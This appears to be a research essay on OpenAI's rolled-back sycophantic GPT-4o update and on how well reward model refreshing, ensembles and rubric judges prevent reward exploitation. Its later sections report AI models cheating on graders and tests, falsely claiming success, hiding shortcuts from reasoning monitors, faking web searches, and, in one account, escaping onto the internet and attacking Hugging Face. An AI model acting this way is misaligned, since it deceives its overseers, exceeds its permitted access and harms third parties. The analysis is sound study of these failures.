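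It also doesn't show that training had become predictable. OpenAI found before release that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent and less honest during training. The GPT-5 system card says models can learn deception during reinforcement learning, because tricking a fallible grader can earn a high reward. That may be what happened to Astra, but the public account gives no cause.

OpenAI has the clearest public record on communication. In August 2026 it published a system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), for an update that gave free users a new default model. The card labels versions by month so readers can tell the August models from the July ones still in use elsewhere. After the GPT-4o rollback, by contrast, reports differed on which version the company had restored.

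OpenAI's promises about using testers' judgement are harder to check. Its account of measuring sycophancy in GPT-5 mentions offline evaluations and early A/B tests, but no alpha phase with volunteers. OpenAI had promised such a phase only "in some cases", so skipping it for GPT-5 would not break the promise. The public could see whether hands-on testers now have more influence only from a case where they disagreed with the quantitative results, and no such case since April 2025 is public.

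### Pressure to make ChatGPT warmer

OpenAI had worked to make GPT-5 less sycophantic, and some users disliked it for that reason. They told the company that it was colder than GPT-4o, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days of the launch, OpenAI let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026.

For about six months, OpenAI sold access to a model that had scored nearly three times as badly as its successor on the company's own sycophancy test. This was a lesser fault than releasing HH, because GPT-5 remained the default and people who used GPT-4o had chosen it. But those people were probably the ones most attached to its manner.

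In mid-October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that customers could now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This fulfilled the promise of more personalization, and it is a reasonable way to handle differences in taste, provided that the setting changes only the tone and doesn't make the advice worse.

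Turley sent his "Code Orange" message, which set a target of 5% more daily users, the same month. According to four employees, he also told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message is good evidence that OpenAI believed the less validating model was driving users away, which gives some support to the target reading.

OpenAI could have attracted users with better search, lower prices or a faster app, without making its models more flattering. Showing that it used flattery to grow would require scores from one unchanged test, run on each default model from August 2025 onwards, and OpenAI has not published such scores.

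In one suggestive later case, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 in mid-March 2026 to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", according to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*. ChatGPT had been ending answers with hooks such as "You'll never believe…", which invite another message. OpenAI's Model Behavior team had complained that HH, too, was overeager to prolong conversations. Less than a year after the rollback, a habit that could keep people talking had again reached the public. Nothing published connects it to the October memo or to a particular reward, and this time OpenAI named the fault in its release notes.

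Complaints about flattery also continued. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users found the flattery as bad as ever, but that the results of the reporter's own five tests didn't match those complaints. Since other users were calling ChatGPT cold, complaints are a poor measure of whether it became more or less sycophantic, though they do show that no single default manner will satisfy everyone.

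### Tests by outsiders

Most outside research has not tested for the praise and validation that made the rolled-back GPT-4o update notorious. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests each had run on the other's models. Anthropic found at least some sycophancy in every model it examined, including its own, except OpenAI's o3. It did not test GPT-5, so the results are from shortly before OpenAI's main attempt to correct the problem.

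Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two independent groups tested GPT-5 that autumn. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice better suited to the particular condition, but could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises significantly better, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

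These results support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was safer for vulnerable people. The weakness in long conversations matters because many of the people GPT-4o harmed most talked to it for hours a day.

Several studies reported in 2026 tested whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes one in which researchers repeated the same false statement to seven models throughout a conversation. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the statement, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. Some developers have reduced this weakness to almost nothing, at least for claims as plainly false as a square having five sides.

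Other models did much worse on a different test. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed climate answers that 15 models had got right. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't give separate results for each model, so it can't show whether ChatGPT had improved.

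Illingworth therefore tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini himself. In 27 conversations he presented three false claims about the climate and then disagreed, posed as an expert or argued from invented evidence. Only one chatbot gave way, which his title identifies as ChatGPT. It stopped correcting him once he said he was a scientist. This was a small test by one person, but it shows that a widely used product still sometimes deferred to claimed authority at the end of 2026.

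By the time such studies are reported, the models they tested can be well out of date. In November 2026 the University of Cincinnati publicised research in which chatbots eventually repeated obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, if users kept insisting. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) notes that the university also said AI companies had made substantial changes since the study.

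The same problem limits an August 2026 study of systems that work through repeated rounds of feedback, as AI agents do. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or invented. When the user then contradicted each answer, right or wrong, and asked the model to reconsider, average accuracy was 6.3 percentage points lower than when the models answered only once. Asking only "Are you sure?" made them change between 4% and 11% of their answers.

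The study tested older models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results don't cover GPT-5 or its successors. Its main measure is how often a model calls a review genuine. The paper reports an average increase of 12.8 points in this rate, but its results for individual models average only 11.2. The rate also doesn't measure agreement with the user, because the user argued that a review was fake whenever the model had called it genuine.

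The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. Under contradiction, the models changed from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%, which should have lowered accuracy by 13.3 points. The reported loss of 6.3 points is possible only if the models' first answers in that condition were much better than their baseline answers. The general worry is sound, since an agent that asks for feedback many times has many chances to give in, but the study is weak evidence of the effect's size.

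### Overcorrection

A developer can reduce sycophancy by making a model disagree more with everyone, including people who are right. OpenAI's revised Model Spec warns against a related excess, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

The complaints about GPT-5 are the most visible evidence of overcorrection, but they are ambiguous. Users who found it cold may have missed GPT-4o's flattery, or ordinary kindness that the new training removed along with it. Tests that cold replies pass easily, such as *ELEPHANT*, can encourage this loss of kindness.

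OpenAI handles the same trade-off more carefully when it measures refusals. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports both how safely the model responds to harmful requests and how helpful it is on legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would do well on the first measure but badly on the second. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to add needlessly judgemental caveats.

OpenAI's published sycophancy results for GPT-5 include no measure of how often the model wrongly disputes correct opinions. Suppose 100 users each state an opinion on a question of fact, and 70 of them are right. The old model disputes 2 of the correct opinions and endorses 12 of the 30 false ones, making 14 mistakes. The new model endorses only 4 of the false opinions but disputes 12 of the correct ones, so it makes 16 mistakes even though sycophancy has fallen by two thirds. OpenAI's scores could detect the drop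 in false opinions endorsed, but not the rise in correct opinions disputed.

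## How far the episode counts against refreshed reward models, ensembles and rubric judges

GPT-5's scores suggest that OpenAI could reduce sycophancy once it measured and penalised it. Whether the April failure still counts against modern training methods depends on what "under control" means and how much each of the usual remedies could have helped.

### Three versions of the claim

HH, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, had become the default model for hundreds of millions of users. It earned reward by flattering people, which OpenAI's Model Spec ruled out. Its release refutes the strongest claim that reward exploitation is under control, which is that it no longer occurs in models the public uses, though researchers claim less than this in print.

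A more modest claim is that exploitation still happens in training but developers catch it before release. The episode is strong evidence that this was not true of OpenAI in spring 2025. Its testers had doubts about HH, but the company released it anyway, a month after releasing GG, which was also too flattering.

Defenders of this view can reply that OpenAI's checks have improved since the rollback. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that misbehaved in ways the existing pre-release tests had missed. Staff noticed the failures during limited internal use, before the faulty version reached the public, and the company paused access while it built new tests and monitoring.

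OpenAI has also developed deployment simulation, which forecasts how often an unreleased model will misbehave by having it reply to real ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares these forecasts with the rates seen after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases. It was also more accurate than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases where the researchers could compare the two.

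These are small numbers, but the method suits a fault like HH's. OpenAI says simulation works better than traditional tests for problems that are reasonably common in ordinary traffic, but worse for rare and severe ones. Simulation may also make memory easier to test. Lambert points out that testing memory normally means inventing users who cover the whole range of normal use, which is almost impossible. Using real conversations avoids this if the simulation keeps what ChatGPT remembered about each user. Someone would still have to think of scoring the replies for flattery.

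The weakest version of the claim that reward exploitation is under control is that it sometimes reaches the public, but developers find and repair it quickly. The speed of the rollback is the best support for this version. OpenAI recognised the problem within three days of releasing the update and had replaced the model two days later. But the replacement was the previous version of GPT-4o, so the rollback removed the sycophancy the update had added and left what was there before. OpenAI's first published evidence of a large fall in sycophancy came with GPT-5 in August, more than three months after the rollback.

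### Refreshing the reward model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) is the best recent test of refresh, which means retraining the reward model on judgements of the current model's responses. It reports repeated rounds of training in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human judges. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round as the retrained reward models came closer to the judges' true preferences, but the gains from each round also shrank. Restarting from the original model each time was reliable but limited what optimization could achieve, and other ways of choosing the starting model often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

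Refreshing the reward model works roughly as its advocates expect when the judges are right. But the benchmark uses its judges' preferences as the ground truth, so the experiments can't show what happens when the judges themselves favor flattery.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish bias in automated checks from bias in human preferences. When a program checks the answers, for instance by running tests on code, a biased reward means the check is badly specified, and a better one would remove the bias. When the reward comes from people's preferences, a consistent bias reflects the people who supplied them, so asking the same people again will reproduce it.

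Repeated rounds of training can make matters worse. Suppose labellers prefer agreement with a false belief to a correction 55% of the time in every round, and the reward model predicts their preferences perfectly. Agreement then has a reward advantage of 0.2 in each round. A model that starts at 30% agreement reaches 54% after one round of training at β = 5. If the developer refreshes the reward model and restarts from the original model, agreement reaches 54% again. If training instead continues from the latest model, and the drift penalty is measured from that model, agreement reaches 76% after the second round and 90% after the third.

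Refreshing a reward model can also lose information about the fault. Once nearly all of a model's responses flatter the user, most new comparisons are between two flattering responses, so labellers can seldom show whether they would prefer a response without flattery. A developer can avoid this by deliberately adding frank responses to the comparisons.

The April update provides some direct evidence against the idea that more human feedback corrects a reward by itself. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. These clicks judged what a deployed model had actually written, much like the data used to refresh a reward model. OpenAI says this feedback likely amplified the sycophancy, but has not said whether it also retrained its primary reward model.

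The episode is much weaker evidence against refreshing a reward model with different judges. Community Alignment's annotators, unlike Chatbot Arena's users, did not favour agreement with invalid claims about morals and personal conflicts. Refreshing the reward model with judgements like theirs might well have reduced HH's flattery. New annotation guidelines may also have helped Meta's character chatbots recover from version 12.

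### Ensembles, and rewards with different aims

Research on reward model ensembles took shape in 2023. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues and noted that the obvious alternative, a larger reward model, is not always feasible. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded more cautiously that year that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it.

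The reason for the guarded verdict is largely statistical. If k reward models make errors of the same typical size σ, and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging the scores of five reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the typical error to 45% of its original size. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 77%, and at 0.9 it is 96%. An error that all five models share in full does not shrink, and taking the lowest score instead of the average doesn't reduce it either, because every score contains it.

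The important question is therefore how much reward models share a bias toward agreement, and experiments by Shapira and colleagues in 2026 give a partial answer. The three public reward models they tested favoured agreement with a user's mistake on similar shares of prompts, but similar shares don't show whether the prompts were the same. If each model had favoured agreement on 35% of prompts, independently of the others, all three would have done so together on only about 4%, and an ensemble could help a good deal. If all three had favoured it on the same prompts, the figure would stay at 35% and an ensemble would do almost nothing.

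The members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing, so their disagreements reveal errors. The reward signals OpenAI lists measure different things, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, so they are not an ensemble. When a user likes a false answer, a reward for correctness and a reward for being liked should disagree, even though neither is wrong.

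Adding such rewards together can let a new one outweigh a sound one. Suppose a correction scores 0 on both the primary reward signal and the click reward, while an agreeing response scores −1.0 on the primary signal and +1.2 on clicks. The agreeing response totals +0.2 and beats the correction. If training used the lower of the two scores, as some ensembles do, the agreeing response would score −1.0 and lose to the correction's 0.

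This rule also has a drawback, because it gives every reward a veto. If users disliked the correction so much that its click score was also −1.0, the two responses would tie. It might be better to count users' approval only if a response passes an honesty check, much as Liu and colleagues gave their length reward only to correct answers. For most of what people ask ChatGPT, a rubric judge or a person would have to do that check.

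The episode provides almost no evidence about true ensembles, which neither of OpenAI's posts on HH mentions. It does count against the looser hope that combining many reward signals is safe because they balance one another.

### Rubric judges

A rubric judge can penalise sycophancy only if someone has written that criterion and given it enough weight. OpenAI had a rule against flattery in its Model Spec, and in its second post it lists compliance with the Model Spec among the things it rewards. It does not say how it scored compliance in April, or whether the score covered sycophancy. If nothing in the reward covered sycophancy, the episode shows only that a rule has no effect on training until someone turns it into a reward. If a judge did penalise flattery, the other rewards outweighed the penalty, which would count more heavily against rubric judges.

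The strongest evidence for rubric judges is the fall in sycophancy with GPT-5, if such a judge supplied GPT-5's sycophancy reward. But the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which judges were told to value supportiveness, suggests that a well-meant criterion can favour the wrong responses.

A judge with good criteria can still miss some flattery, and training will then favour what it misses. In an invented example, a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. Users' approval adds 0.4 to the reward for each of these responses, and the judge deducts 1.0 from the nine in ten it recognises, so the responses it misses keep the 0.4.

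| Stage | Responses the judge flags | Responses that actually agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 30% |
| After training at β = 5 | 1.4% | 25% |
| After training at β = 10 | 0.03% | 70% |

A developer who used the same judge for the reward and the test would see the problem disappear from the test results even as it more than doubled. If approval were not rewarded, the responses the judge fails to recognise would have no advantage over corrections, so missing them would do little harm.

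Google has published a real case with a similar pattern. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's safety report. Terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs of cheating did, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

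In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, so the penalty was probably why the model stopped mentioning it. The run was small, was not part of any production model, and concerned cheating on tasks rather than flattery. It is still the best evidence for Adler's worry that training may only teach a model to hide its flattery.

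Models may also learn to favour the judge's preferences over the person's. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an experiment by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research. They fine-tuned o3 on information about what people wanted and what its grader preferred, then observed what it did when the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, increasingly so as training progressed. The survey also reports that Alibaba's Qwen team could reduce cheating by monitoring and penalising particular patterns of activity, but could not eliminate it.

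This evidence supports using rubric judges, but not relying on them alone. People who did not help write the rubric should also score some of the responses, and the developer should change the judge if its scores start to diverge from theirs.

### What an undisclosed pipeline can test

OpenAI has not said which of the three remedies it used in April 2025, and this is the main limit on what anyone can infer from the episode. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failure like this one has a 2% chance of occurring if a remedy works and the developer is using it, and a 20% chance otherwise. If OpenAI certainly used the remedy, the failure is ten times as likely if the remedy doesn't work as if it does, which is strong evidence against the remedy. If there is only a 50% chance that OpenAI used it, the ratio falls to 1.8. At a 10% chance, the ratio is 1.1, and the failure is almost no evidence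 against the remedy.

Much of this uncertainty doesn't apply to the click reward, because we know that OpenAI added it and that nothing else in the pipeline was enough to counteract it. There is no public sign that OpenAI used ensembles at all, so the lower figures are more appropriate for them.

The episode tests OpenAI as an organisation more directly than it tests these methods. The company had a written standard, experienced specialists, several kinds of pre-release check and strong commercial reasons to avoid public ridicule. People who are confident because they trust the competence of leading developers should therefore lower their confidence more than people who rely on experiments with ensembles.

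Even if OpenAI did not use these remedies, the episode still weakens the optimists' case. Their claim is about routine production, and a remedy has no effect there if a leading company leaves it out of its most widely used product. The episode would cast doubt on the methods themselves if OpenAI had used all three, and on whether companies apply them when in a hurry if it had used none. Failure to apply the methods is easier to fix, but users in April 2025 would have received the same flattering model in either case.

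### Goblins, calculators and other reward failures

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest parallel to HH. It explains why OpenAI's models, beginning with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI noticed the increase but did not find it alarming until it grew with GPT-5.4.

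ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times that of other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI compared pairs of training outputs for the same task, one with a creature and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature version higher.

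The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI had rewarded it. As mentions of goblins increased with that personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also found many responses with goblins in the data for supervised fine-tuning, so the next model could learn the habit from an earlier model's responses. It warns that preference data can pass on a habit in the same way, which is another difficulty for refreshing reward models.

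The goblin mentions were harmless, and nobody writing a rubric beforehand would have thought to forbid them. But the case weakens the claim that developers find and repair such faults quickly. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first saw the pattern clearly. It also removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. For its coding product, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the prompt.

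The investigation also supports the optimists' view, because OpenAI traced a released model's habit to one reward among many. The same method could work for flattery. Running the comparison on the training outputs behind HH would show whether the click reward scored flattering responses higher and by how much, but OpenAI has published no such analysis.

GPT-5.1 had a second reward-related fault, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by a forum user, Jayjader. A training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, so the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. This made up most of its deceptive behaviour after release. The cause was an ordinary programming error, which supports the view that such failures are fixable, but OpenAI still released the model that had learned from it.

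Other developers have similar problems. Dragan and Popa report that in rare cases Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading during training, although it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such sabotage. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking as they use more reinforcement learning for tasks such as programming.

Most of the numbers come from studies of coding agents. Rogero cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one early set of tasks. The research group Transluce studied real coding sessions and found that nearly 2% contained flagrant or highly consequential cases of misreporting success or evading review.

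It is unclear whether models are cheating more or less over time. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of figures from Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. When the prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates fell to 20% and 37.5%. But METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested on them, and three studies in Rogero's survey give conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more. Most recently, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

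These cases make it hard to dismiss HH as a freak event, but they don't all have the same cause. A coding agent that tampers with its tests exploits a faulty check, and a better check would stop that trick. HH probably exploited something people really like. Progress against cheating in code could therefore continue for years without making users' approval a safer reward.

### Which failures become public

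The public record is a poor sample of what happens in training, because companies write postmortems about failures that people have already noticed. The best-known failures are crude or funny. Goblins, for example, are easy to count and easy to admit. But if a model agreed slightly too readily with people about their divorces, users might not post screenshots and the company might not investigate.

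Some failures are discovered only by luck. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months in 2026, first passing messages to one another and later using administrator access. The company found out in early July because the system crashed. It fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Shortly afterwards they escaped onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

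Catching cheating may depend more on luck as models become more aware of how developers assess them. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how tasks were graded or overseen during some of their reinforcement learning. This reasoning makes it easier for a model to cheat where nobody is checking, though a model that reasons this way is not necessarily cheating.

Selection also works in the other direction, because companies rarely publish postmortems of updates that went well. If HH was the only failure among GPT-4o's five major updates in its first year, the failure rate was 20%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 72%. Counting GG as a failure too raises the rate to 40%, with an interval of 5% to 85%. Both calculations treat the updates as independent, although each one built on the model before it, so the true uncertainty is greater.
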